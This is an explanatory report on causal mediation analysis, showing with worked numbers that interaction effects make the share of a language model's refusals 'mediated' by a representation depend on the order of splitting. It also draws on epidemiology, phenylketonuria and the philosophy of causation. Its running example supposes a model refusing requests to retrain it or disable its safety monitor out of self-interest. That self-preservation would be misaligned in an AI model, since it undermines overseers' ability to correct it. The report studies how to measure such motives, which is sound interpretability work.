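# Why interaction effects make the share of behavior mediated by a representation ill-defined

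## What it means to say a representation mediates a share of behavior

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models sometimes attribute a percentage of a behavior to a cause, as in the claim "N percent of this model's refusals are driven by self-interest." Self-interest here means that the model acts on considerations about what happens to it, such as shutdown or retraining. To support the claim, a researcher would look for activity inside the model that carries information about the model itself, alter it, and measure how many refusals disappear. Researchers usually turn such an experiment into a percentage using causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework that splits a cause's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

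Researchers publish percentages of this kind. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), for instance, reports that a single internal mechanism accounts for 67.1% of an effect on how often Google's Gemma 3 27B abstains from answering. Whether such a percentage has a single correct value depends on what the researcher changed inside the model and which comparison the percentage is based on.

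### Representations and three ways to intervene on them

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as the language of the prompt or how dangerous a request is. A self-representation carries information about the model itself, for example that the system the user wants to retrain is the one processing the prompt. It does not have to express any interest of the model's own.

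*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the places where the pattern can be found: a single neuron (one number in a layer), an attention head (a component that moves information between word positions), a whole layer, or a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons). Directions are popular because they often match a human concept better than single neurons do, but there are infinitely many of them, so researchers need tools to find the relevant ones. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits activations into many separate features.

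Finding a pattern that tracks a concept does not establish that the model uses that pattern. Mueller and colleagues warn that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without mediating it. In their example, a model refuses a request, and the cause may be either an underlying concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. Researchers have to intervene on the model to tell these causes apart.

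Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component or feature or sets it to a neutral value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces them with their average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) ablated one direction at every layer and every position in the text. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions then refused far fewer, and adding the same direction made them refuse harmless ones. The title did much to popularize describing refusal as "mediated", but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several geometrically distinct refusal directions,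 not just one. Researchers have since ablated narrower targets. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated groups of 250 features in Gemma-2-9B-IT and counted refusals of harmful requests separately from refusals of prompts about the model itself.

Steering adds something where ablation takes it away. The researcher picks a direction and adds it to the model's activations to strengthen what it represents, or subtracts it to weaken it. The update in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) has this form:

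h ← h + cV

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, V for the chosen direction and c for a number that sets the strength.

A successful steering experiment doesn't by itself show what normally drives a model's behavior. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three properties of a representation: availability (the model encodes the information), recruitment (the model uses it spontaneously when choosing) and susceptibility (changing it can change the choice). In ordinary processing, the base version of Qwen2.5 recruited a representation of incentives only weakly, but amplifying that representation directly still shifted the decision. Steering alone therefore establishes susceptibility, while the claim that a model is "driven by self-interest" also requires evidence of recruitment.

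Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites some chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks whether "Paris" has become more likely relative to "Rome" as the next word. The two prompts share their language, their grammar and the kind of fact they ask for, so any shift must come from activity that deals with the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out activity that deals with language. The formal definitions of direct and indirect effects describe this same operation.

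### Exposure, mediator and outcome

Mediation analysis involves three variables. The exposure is the cause under study, the outcome is the behavior or condition it affects, and the mediator is a variable that the exposure changes and that then changes the outcome. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug is the exposure, the aspirin is the mediator, and the patient's health is the outcome.

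Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this scheme to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", OpenAI's GPT-2 continued with "he" about 3.1% of the time and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the input changes and everything inside the model changes with it. Vig and colleagues expressed it as a proportional increase, about 92.6 here. Most work on mediation uses a plain difference, as do all the definitions below.

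For the claim about refusals, take as the baseline input a request to write a script that retrains some unrelated model. The new input asks for a script that retrains the model now reading the request. The mediator is the self-representation, and the outcome is the percentage of replies that are refusals. Write a' for the baseline input and a for the new one. M(a) is the value the mediator takes when the input is a, and Y is the outcome. Then

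Y(a, M(a'))

is the refusal rate when the model receives the new request while its self-representation stays at the value it would have had under the baseline request. The total effect is Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')), the difference between two ordinary runs with no tampering.

In medicine, nobody can observe a crossed quantity like Y(a, M(a')) directly, because that would require treating a patient while holding their aspirin intake at what it would have been without treatment. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each person goes through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. But as Vig and colleagues point out, a researcher can rerun a language model on the same input under any intervention, and activation patching produces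 the crossed runs. So if a share is ambiguous in a language model, collecting more data will not resolve the ambiguity.

### Pure and total effects

With two inputs and two values of the mediator, there are four possible runs, and four of the differences between them could reasonably be called direct or indirect effects.

| Effect | What changes | What stays fixed | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
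| Pure indirect effect | Mediator | Input at baseline | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a', M(a')) |
| Total indirect effect | Mediator | Input at its new value | Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) |
| Pure direct effect | Input | Mediator at baseline | Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a')) |
| Total direct effect | Input | Mediator at its new value | Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a', M(a)) |

In the refusal example, the pure indirect effect is how many points refusals rise when the researcher keeps the harmless baseline request and switches only the self-representation to its new value. The total indirect effect is how many points refusals fall when the researcher keeps the request to retrain the model and returns the self-representation to baseline. A reader told that self-interest "drives" a share of refusals probably thinks of the total indirect effect, since it concerns refusals that would go away. But "drives" could also mean that self-interest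 is enough to produce refusals by itself, which is closer to the pure indirect effect.

The definitions began with the question of what fraction of an effect bypasses an intermediate variable. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the epidemiologist's work, illustrates it with a trial of an anti-smoking program in smokers with normal blood pressure. Doctors check for new hypertension after one year and count heart attacks after two. If quitting reduces both, the question is what fraction of the reduction in heart attacks does not come through blood pressure. Robins and Greenland answered with the pure direct effect, which compares heart attacks with and without the program while holding each person's hypertension status where it would have been without the program. They paired it with the total indirect effect. The two always sum to the total effect because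 Y(a, M(a')), the outcome under the program with hypertension status held at its no-program value, enters one with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign and cancels. The fraction is the pure direct effect divided by the total effect.

Pearl adopted their direct effect in 2001 under the new name "natural direct effect", and added an indirect effect that holds the exposure at baseline. One of his illustrations is sex discrimination in hiring, with sex as the exposure and qualifications as the mediator. The indirect effect is then the change in how many men get hired if men had women's qualifications while employers went on treating them as men. In the terms of the table this is the pure indirect effect. It also has a partner with which it always sums to the total effect, namely the total direct effect. Each of these pairs joins a pure effect to a total one. No identity forces the two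 pure effects to sum to the total effect, and none forces the two total ones to. (Epidemiologists also use a controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at one chosen level for everybody; it comes in with the case of smoking and lung cancer.)

Papers now use these names inconsistently. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the pure one, and Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele in using the term for the total indirect effect, and they acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. Two papers can therefore report a "natural indirect effect" for the same attention head in the same model and be referring to different experiments. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the problem by writing "pure natural" and "total natural" each time. This report uses "pure"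 and "total", as in the table, whatever a source calls them. "Proportion mediated" means the total indirect effect divided by the total effect unless the text gives another numerator.

The same distinction applies to activation patching, where researchers usually call the new input "clean" and the baseline "corrupted". Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that denoising, which inserts clean activity into a run on the corrupted input, computes the pure indirect effect. Noising, which inserts corrupted activity into a clean run, computes the total indirect effect. Noising is the current default for ranking components by importance, so most patching scores are total indirect effects. Mean ablation inserts an average that no single input produces, so its result doesn't exactly match any of the four effects, and a percentage based on it needs its own explanation.

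### When the shares add up

Suppose that the self-representation contributes 30 percentage points to the refusal rate, and that everything else about the new request, such as its resemblance to tampering with a safety system, contributes 60. The two contributions simply add. With invented numbers, and a baseline refusal rate of 5%, the four runs look like this:

| Request | Self-representation | Refusal rate |
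|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 5% |
| Baseline | New | 35% |
| New | Baseline | 65% |
| New | New | 95% |

The total effect is 95 − 5 = 90 points. The pure indirect effect is 35 − 5 = 30 points, and the total indirect effect is 95 − 65 = 30 points. Both direct effects are 60 points (65 − 5 and 95 − 35). The researcher can switch the self-representation on under the baseline request, switch it off under the new one, or measure either direct effect and subtract it from 90. All three methods give an indirect effect of 30 points, so the self-representation unambiguously mediates one third of the total effect.

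That third is a share of the 90-point difference between two particular requests, and another baseline could give another figure. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this dependence with a pair of prompts about which country Angela Merkel or Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the components that handle the person but misses any that work identically for both, such as those that make the answer a country. A third mediated by a self-representation is also not necessarily a third driven by self-interest. The representation may supply only the fact that the request concerns this model, which then triggers a trained rule against tampering with AI systems. Showing that concern for its own future influenced the model's behavior would take further evidence about what the representation contains and how later layers use it.

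The arithmetic works because the mediator has the same effect whichever request the model receives. This is always true in linear models. Pearl proved that in a linear model the natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total, because the effect of moving from baseline to the new value is always equal and opposite to the effect of moving back. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a weaker sufficient condition. They show that the effects also sum if, over the range that the four runs cover, the outcome is one function of the mediator plus another function of everything that bypasses it. They checked 129 small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from human-written programs, and in 99 of them the effects added almost exactly for every mediator and every pair of inputs.

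Effects in trained models can also be nearly additive. Vig and colleagues found that the total gender-bias effect in GPT-2 roughly equaled the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a nonlinear network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the result for attention heads to the prompts, which differed by a single pronoun and so changed the activations only slightly. A request to retrain the model and a request to retrain an unfamiliar model may differ by much more than a pronoun. If the self-representation interacts with anything else the request changes, so that its effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, its share of the behavior is no longer guaranteed to have a single value.

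## A two-part model of refusal in which the shares do not add up

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of interaction and can be checked by hand. The exposure is a harmful request for a script that disables the safety monitor watching the model. The baseline is a matched benign request for a script that disables the screensaver on the user's laptop. Only the harmful request activates a self-representation. The two relevant parts of the model are this self-representation and everything else that the harmful request changes, such as a representation of danger. A researcher uses activation patching to set each part to its state under one request or the other, which gives four combinations, and records how often the model refuses in each.

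| Request | Self-representation | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | At its benign value | 0.05 |
| Benign | Patched to its harmful-request value | 0.15 |
| Harmful | Patched down to its benign value | 0.45 |
| Harmful | Intact | 0.95 |

The total effect is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Activating the self-representation under the benign request adds 0.10, the pure indirect effect. Sending the harmful request while holding the self-representation at its benign value adds 0.40, the pure direct effect. These two effects sum to 0.50, which is 0.40 less than the total effect.

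The two total effects, by contrast, add up to more than the whole effect they are supposed to divide. Patching the self-representation down under the harmful request lowers refusal by 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which is the total indirect effect. The total direct effect, which compares the two requests with the self-representation active in both, is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. Their sum is 1.30, or 144% of the whole effect.

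### The three-way identity

The missing 0.40 is the mediated interaction, the part of the total effect that needs both the new input and the change it makes in the mediator. Name the four refusal probabilities, from the top of the table to the bottom, after the parts that are active: Y_neither, Y_self, Y_rest and Y_both. (Y_rest, for example, is short for Y(a, M(a')).) With INT as the abbreviation for the interaction, the definition is

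INT = Y_both − Y_self − Y_rest + Y_neither

which here gives 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.40. Once it has a term of its own, the parts always sum to the whole:

Total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + INT

To prove this, write out the right-hand side in full:

[Y_rest − Y_neither] + [Y_self − Y_neither] + [Y_both − Y_self − Y_rest + Y_neither]

Y_rest and Y_self each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Y_neither appears twice with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, which leaves one minus. The sum is therefore Y_both − Y_neither, the total effect. This identity holds for any four numbers, regardless of how the model works. VanderWeele proposed the three-way split for epidemiology, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived the same identity for a single component of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

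The interaction may look like a leftover, defined so that the sum comes out right. But it also measures something specific. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes it as the change in the exposure's effect when the mediator moves from its baseline value to its new one. In the example, the harmful request raises refusals by 0.40 when the self-representation is inactive and by 0.80 when it is active, a difference of 0.40. Grouping the same four runs the other way gives the change in the mediator's effect when the request changes: the self-representation adds 0.10 under the benign request and 0.50 under the harmful one, which is again a difference of 0.40. It follows that

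Total indirect effect = pure indirect effect + INT

Total direct effect = pure direct effect + INT

Each total effect contains the whole interaction. Adding the two together counts it twice, which is why their sum overshoots 0.90 by exactly 0.40.

### Two orders of splitting

A researcher who wants only two parts, one direct and one indirect, has to put the interaction into one of them. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, explain the choice by treating a change in the exposure as information that can flow along two paths, one straight to the outcome and one through the mediator. The researcher opens one path while the other is closed, then opens the second as well, and can start with either path.

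| Order | First step | Second step | Mediator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the request, then self-representation | 0.05 to 0.45 (pure direct, 0.40) | 0.45 to 0.95 (total indirect, 0.50) | 0.50 / 0.90 = 56% |
| Self-representation, then rest of the request | 0.05 to 0.15 (pure indirect, 0.10) | 0.15 to 0.95 (total direct, 0.80) | 0.10 / 0.90 = 11% |

Both orders start at 0.05, end at 0.95 and leave nothing out. The interaction cannot show up at the first step, because only one of the two parts is active then. It shows up at the second step, so whichever part the researcher activates last receives all 0.40 of it. The two percentages differ for no other reason. (Dividing the interaction equally gives a third figure; the diabetes drug trial works through that rule.)

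The proportion mediated, as defined earlier, has the total indirect effect in its numerator, so it is 56%. That definition is a convention, and 11% is still a correct measure of how much of the rise in refusals the self-representation can produce under the benign request.

### Redundant causes

The gap can also be in the opposite direction. A second constructed model receives the same two requests and, without intervention, refuses them exactly as often as the first, but in this model either part alone is nearly enough to cause a refusal.

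| Request | Self-representation | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | At its benign value | 0.05 |
| Benign | Patched to its harmful-request value | 0.75 |
| Harmful | Patched down to its benign value | 0.80 |
| Harmful | Intact | 0.95 |

The total effect is again 0.90, but the pure indirect effect is now 0.70 and the pure direct effect is 0.75, which sum to 1.45. The interaction, 0.95 − 0.75 − 0.80 + 0.05 = −0.55, accounts for the difference. The total indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. The self-representation's share is 0.70 / 0.90 = 78% if it is counted first and 0.15 / 0.90 = 17% if it is counted last.

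In the first model, a part got more credit when it was added last. Here it gets less, because the part added first already produces most of the refusals. Suppose two researchers both measure accurately. One only suppresses the self-representation under harmful requests, sees refusals fall from 95% to 80%, and concludes that it is a minor influence. The other only activates it under benign requests, sees refusals rise from 5% to 75%, and concludes that it is the main cause.

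### What the sign of the interaction means

A positive interaction means that two causes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. In the pure case, neither has any effect without the other. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, illustrate this with acid reflux, which inflames the esophagus and can thereby lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only if the reflux persists. They contrast this with high radiation exposure that damages the gonads. That damage is permanent and causes infertility whether or not the radiation continues, so the effect is purely mediated and there is no interaction.

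Their most extreme example comes from clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one adult turns female and then needs a male to produce offspring. The group of males is the exposure, the female is the mediator, and neither produces offspring without the other. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a pharmacological example from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body and then acts with them against the disease, but neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone. In both examples, the pure effects are zero and the interaction is the entire total effect, so the mediator's share is 0% in one order and 100% in the other.

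A negative interaction means the causes overlap, so one can back up the other. Interpretability researchers describe both situations with logic gates. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that responds to two others, A and B. If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), inserting clean activity into A alone on a corrupted run has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but inserting corrupted activity into A on a clean run turns C off. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), restoring either one turns C on, but removing either one has no effect, because the other is enough. Restoring measures the pure indirect effect and removing measures the total indirect effect, so the two patching directions disagree for the same reason as the two orders of splitting.

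Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third gate, the ADDER, in which the contributions sum. They argue that removing activity fully recovers AND gates but can miss parts of OR gates, that restoring activity does the reverse, and that only ADDER gates are fully recovered by both methods. When they applied a combination of the two methods to language models, they found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths that serve different necessary functions. The first constructed model behaves like a leaky AND gate and the second like a leaky OR gate.

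The sign of the interaction does not identify a mechanism, however. Suppose that neither part ever prevents a refusal. The interaction then equals the fraction of replies that become refusals only when both parts are active, minus the fraction for which either part alone is enough. An interaction of 0.40 could be 0.40 minus 0 or 0.50 minus 0.10, and the four probabilities are consistent with both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found attention heads in GPT-2 that had interactions of the same sign but related differently to the rest of the network. Some heads with a positive interaction contributed only when other heads were active, while others pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

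### When the two splits agree

The two splits give the mediator the same share exactly when the interaction is zero, provided that there is a total effect to divide. In terms of the four runs, the condition is

Y_both + Y_neither = Y_rest + Y_self

For the shares to add up, the two ordinary runs must have the same sum as the two crossed runs. In statistical terms, the splits match component by component when the treatment and the mediator do not interact on the additive scale, and otherwise they generally differ (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026, *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*).

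With its other three numbers unchanged, the first model would need an intact refusal probability of 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.55, instead of 0.95, to meet the condition. The second model would need 0.80 + 0.75 − 0.05 = 1.50, which is impossible for a probability. The effects of two causes this strong cannot add up on a scale that stops at 1, so part of the apparent redundancy may come from the choice of scale. The same problem comes up again with Gemma 3's abstentions.

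The size of the interaction depends partly on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that when the outcome is a smooth function of the activations,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where δ_M is the change that the new input makes in the mediator's output, δ_B is the change it makes in everything that bypasses the mediator, and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the outcome curves over the range of the four runs. The interaction vanishes if the mediator doesn't move, if nothing else moves, or if the curvature does not link the two movements. A researcher can therefore shrink the gap between 11% and 56% by choosing two requests that are more alike. The two shares will then agree more closely about a smaller contrast, but the model will be just as capable of interaction as before.

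A statistical model can also hide the gap by assumption. Write A = 1 for the harmful request and M = 1 for an active self-representation, and 0 otherwise. The first constructed model is then

Y = 0.05 + 0.40A + 0.10M + 0.40AM

The coefficient of the product AM is the interaction. Fu (2024) notes in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* that the linear models researchers have traditionally used for mediation omit this product term and so implicitly assume that the two versions of each effect are equal. Such a regression would give a single percentage for the self-representation, but it could not reproduce all four refusal rates. Nguyen and colleagues consider the no-interaction assumption too restrictive because researchers sometimes have good reason to expect an interaction.

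### Why better measurement does not choose between them

Suppose the researcher samples 10,000 independent replies in each of the four cells of the first model. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty from sampling, would be about 0.004 for the pure indirect effect and about 0.005 for the total indirect effect. Ten million replies would make both standard errors smaller, but the estimates would converge to 0.10 and 0.50. The gap of 0.40 between them would remain because it is a feature of the model, not a result of sampling error. A more accurate way of reading or patching the self-representation could change the four numbers, but it would not determine which cell to pass through on the way from 0.05 to 0.95.

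In medicine, the crossed cells are missing, but the same choice would remain if they were filled in. Nabi and Benkeser consider a vaccine that prevents infection but may cause heart inflammation, as infection can. They describe a hypothetical marker, present before vaccination, that shows who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. With this marker and some further assumptions, researchers could work out how often the inflammation would occur if people were vaccinated but their infections stayed as they would have been without the vaccine. This would fill in a missing cell, whereas the constructed refusal models have every cell filled from the start.

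Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, calls the existence of two splits a "glaring problem" and tries to resolve it on principle. Lee reasons that an interaction requires treatment and mediator together, so it can occur only in people whose mediator is present when they receive treatment. Lee therefore prefers to report the interaction separately. If there must be only two parts, Lee adds the interaction to the direct effect, which would make the self-representation's share 11%.

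But Lee acknowledges that the preferred split reverses when treatment and control are swapped. Suppose the researcher asks why the model complies with the benign request, and so uses the harmful request as the baseline. The total effect becomes a fall of 0.90 in refusals, and Lee's rule now gives the self-representation 0.50 of it, or 56%. The interpretation of the interaction also reverses. Two causes that are jointly needed for refusal are redundant causes of compliance, because removing either one prevents many of the refusals. One could defend 11% by arguing that a harmful request is the natural "treatment", but that is a decision about which question to ask, and the four runs are the same under both labels.

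Nguyen and colleagues agree that the research question must determine which split to use. In their view, the two splits reveal an assumption in the original question rather than a weakness in the method. The question assumes that the total effect consists of two separate parts that do not interact. They also insist that researchers define the effect they want before asking whether data can reveal it and how to estimate it. If researchers take a direct effect for granted and ask whether there is also a mediated effect, they recommend counting the direct path first, which gives the self-representation 56% here. If researchers take mediation for granted and ask whether anything else is at work, they recommend the reverse order, which gives the self-representation 11%. If researchers only want to describe how the request leads to refusal, without a prior interest in either path, they recommend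 reporting both splits.

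## Phenylketonuria: a disease wholly due to each of two causes

In the disease phenylketonuria, as in the clownfish, the interaction is the entire effect. About one newborn in 12,000 has phenylketonuria, an inherited defect in the enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in ordinary food. If a child with the defect eats normally, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and can cause intellectual disability and seizures. The same child can expect normal health on a diet low in phenylalanine, so many countries screen newborns for the defect. Children without the defect can eat phenylalanine safely.

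Slightly simplified, so that untreated children always come to harm and treated ones never do, the disease looks like this:

| Enzyme defect | Diet | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | Low in phenylalanine | 0% |
| No | Ordinary | 0% |
| Yes | Low in phenylalanine | 0% |
| Yes | Ordinary | 100% |

Neither cause has any effect alone, so the interaction is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100 points. Diet is not a mediator, since the defect does not change what a child eats. Dividing an effect is therefore difficult wherever two causes interact, even if neither works through the other.

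### Why the fractions can exceed 100 percent

Epidemiologists often describe such cases with a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. Each member of the set is a component cause. Because a minimal set has no superfluous members, blocking any one of them keeps that set from producing the disease. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to more than one.

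In phenylketonuria, the genetic defect and dietary phenylalanine are components of the same sufficient cause. All of the harm is attributable to the defect, because none would occur without it, and all of it is attributable to the diet for the same reason. Both fractions are correct, and they sum to 200%. The sum can be higher when more causes are needed. *The causal pie model*, an article that applies Rothman's scheme to biology, counts five things that a house light needs (a bulb, wiring, a switch, a grid and a power source) and arrives at "500% causality".

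The usual measure is the attributable fraction, which Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes as

AF = [P(D) − P(D | unexposed)] / P(D)

P(D) is the risk of disease in the whole population, and P(D | unexposed) is the risk among people without the exposure. For phenylketonuria, P(D | unexposed) is zero whichever cause counts as the exposure, so the fraction is 1 in both cases.

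Most diseases are less extreme than phenylketonuria. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 12 − 3 = 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%, and alcohol for 12 − 4 = 8 of every 12, or 67%. These shares add up to 142% because both include the 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 cases due to the interaction. The same double counting produced the 144% in the first refusal model.

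People who forget this can go badly wrong. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that far less than 40% remained. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, because it assumes that each cancer has only one cause. (The 40% may still have been too high, but the subtraction could not show it.)

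The shares can also sum to less than 100%. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, consider people who acquire the components of two complete sufficient causes. Neither cause's share includes these cases, because removing one cause leaves the other in place. In the second refusal model, removing the self-representation eliminated 17% of the total effect and removing everything else would eliminate 22%, for a sum of 39%.

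### One mechanism, four populations

A different kind of percentage comes from asking how much of the variation in a trait goes with variation in each cause. Geneticists call the genetic portion heritability. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an article first published in 1974, argued that such portions describe a particular population and not the way the causes work. The standard method, analysis of variance, starts from an equation like this:

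Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's trait and μ is the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction and e is the remainder. G and E are averages over the people in the population, so they change when its composition changes.

Phenylketonuria makes this easy to check. Each invented population below has 1,000 children, and diet is unrelated to who has the defect.

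| Population | Have the defect | Eat an ordinary diet | Children harmed | Variance: genes | Variance: diet | Variance: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100% | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 10% | 100 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| C | 50% | 90% | 450 | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| D | 90% | 50% | 450 | 9% | 82% | 9% |

In population C, the average risk is 0.45. The risk is 0.90 among children with the defect and 0 among the others, so each group's risk differs from the average by 0.45, and the genetic variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. The total variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, so the genetic share is 0.2025 / 0.2475 = 82%. The same steps give the other figures.

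Populations C and D have the same number of harmed children, but the disease looks overwhelmingly genetic in one and dietary in the other. In all four populations, the biology is the same and the attributable fraction is 100% for each cause.

Population A also shows why a highly heritable disease can still be treatable. All of the variation in that population is genetic, but a change of diet would prevent every case. Lewontin calls it a fallacy to think that high heritability makes a disease untreatable, and points out that if this were true, inborn errors of metabolism, which include phenylketonuria, would be "forever incurable".

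A variance share also doesn't predict the effect of removing a source of variation. Suppose that half of 1,000 children have the defect and 10% eat an ordinary diet. Then 50 are harmed, and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Giving everyone the low-phenylalanine diet reduces the variance to zero. Giving everyone the ordinary diet also eliminates all dietary variation, but it harms 500 children and raises the variance to 0.25, more than five times its original value.

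Lewontin wanted researchers to study what he called the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four-row table at the start of this section is one, and so are the tables of refusal rates for the constructed models. He accepted that the analysis of variance can reveal how the causes work, but only when the effects of genes and environment simply add. In other cases, he urged his colleagues to "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

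A cause's strength can still be measured in some ways, but the result is hard to separate from the circumstances. Rothman and Greenland note that a cause's measured effect depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. Switching a randomly chosen child from a low-phenylalanine diet to an ordinary one raises the average risk of harm by 1 in 12,000. Among children with the genetic defect, the same switch raises the risk by 100 percentage points. Likewise, a self-representation that matters only when a request also looks dangerous will seem to have little effect in a test set of mostly harmless prompts.

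### When "how much was due to each?" has an answer

In Lewontin's simplest example, two men build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man lays all the bricks while his partner prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of brick and mortar would not sensibly tell us how much of the wall each man built.

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), Elliott Sober contrasts a particle accelerating under both gravity and electricity with a corn plant. Each force's contribution is the extra acceleration it provides, so one can compare the two forces for a single particle. But a corn plant reaches no height at all without both genes and an environment, so there seems to be no way to say how many centimeters each supplied to a single plant. Biologists instead compare how much height varies with each factor across a population.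 Sober concludes that science has no single way of apportioning causal responsibility. Northcott (2006) recounts this argument and replies to it in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*.

In Northcott's invented example, a cheap strain of corn with the weakest fertilizer grows to 75 cm, and an expensive strain with the best fertilizer grows to 145 cm. The strain accounts for 10 cm of the 70 cm difference and the fertilizer for 60 cm, whichever the farmer changes first. The full 145 cm cannot be divided this way, because there would be no plant at all without genes or without an environment. In phenylketonuria, even the difference cannot be divided, because the whole effect appears only when the second cause is added, whichever cause that is.

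Northcott nevertheless rejects Sober's conclusion and proposes one formula for all these cases. The efficacy of a cause C is

E(C & W₁) − E(C₀ & W₀)

where E is the size of the effect, C₀ is a chosen alternative to C, and W₁ and W₀ are background conditions kept as similar as possible. If the alternative is no genes, genes have an efficacy of 145 cm. If it is an environment in which nothing grows, the environment also has an efficacy of 145 cm. Northcott sees no paradox in this, since the two together still have an efficacy of 145 cm and not 290. With ordinary alternatives the numbers change: the best fertilizer adds 45 cm over the average of the other two, and the expensive strain adds 7.5 cm over the average of the other strains.

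This is the strongest reply to the claim that questions about a single case are meaningless. For an untreated child with phenylketonuria, the formula gives the defect 100 points, the diet 100 points and the pair 100 points. Each number is definite once someone has chosen the alternative to compare against. But the numbers for the defect and the diet don't sum to the number for the pair, whereas a percentage "due to" a cause sounds like a portion of a whole.

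### No share, or several?

The claim that no share exists is easy to confuse with the claim that several shares exist and measure different things. The first is true of portions, because nothing in the mechanism of phenylketonuria divides a child's disability into a genetic part and a dietary part. The second is true of attributable fractions and shares of variance, which have exact values in each of the four populations.

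The dispute among philosophers over whether causation comes in degrees is partly about which claim to stress. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) defends degrees with an example in which two people pick 1,000 apples, one picking 600 and the other 400. A larger portion of the outcome depends on the first person. The example works because apples, like bricks, come in separate units. Demirtas acknowledges that it is harder to see how portions would apply when several people kill someone, and a single case of phenylketonuria raises the same difficulty.

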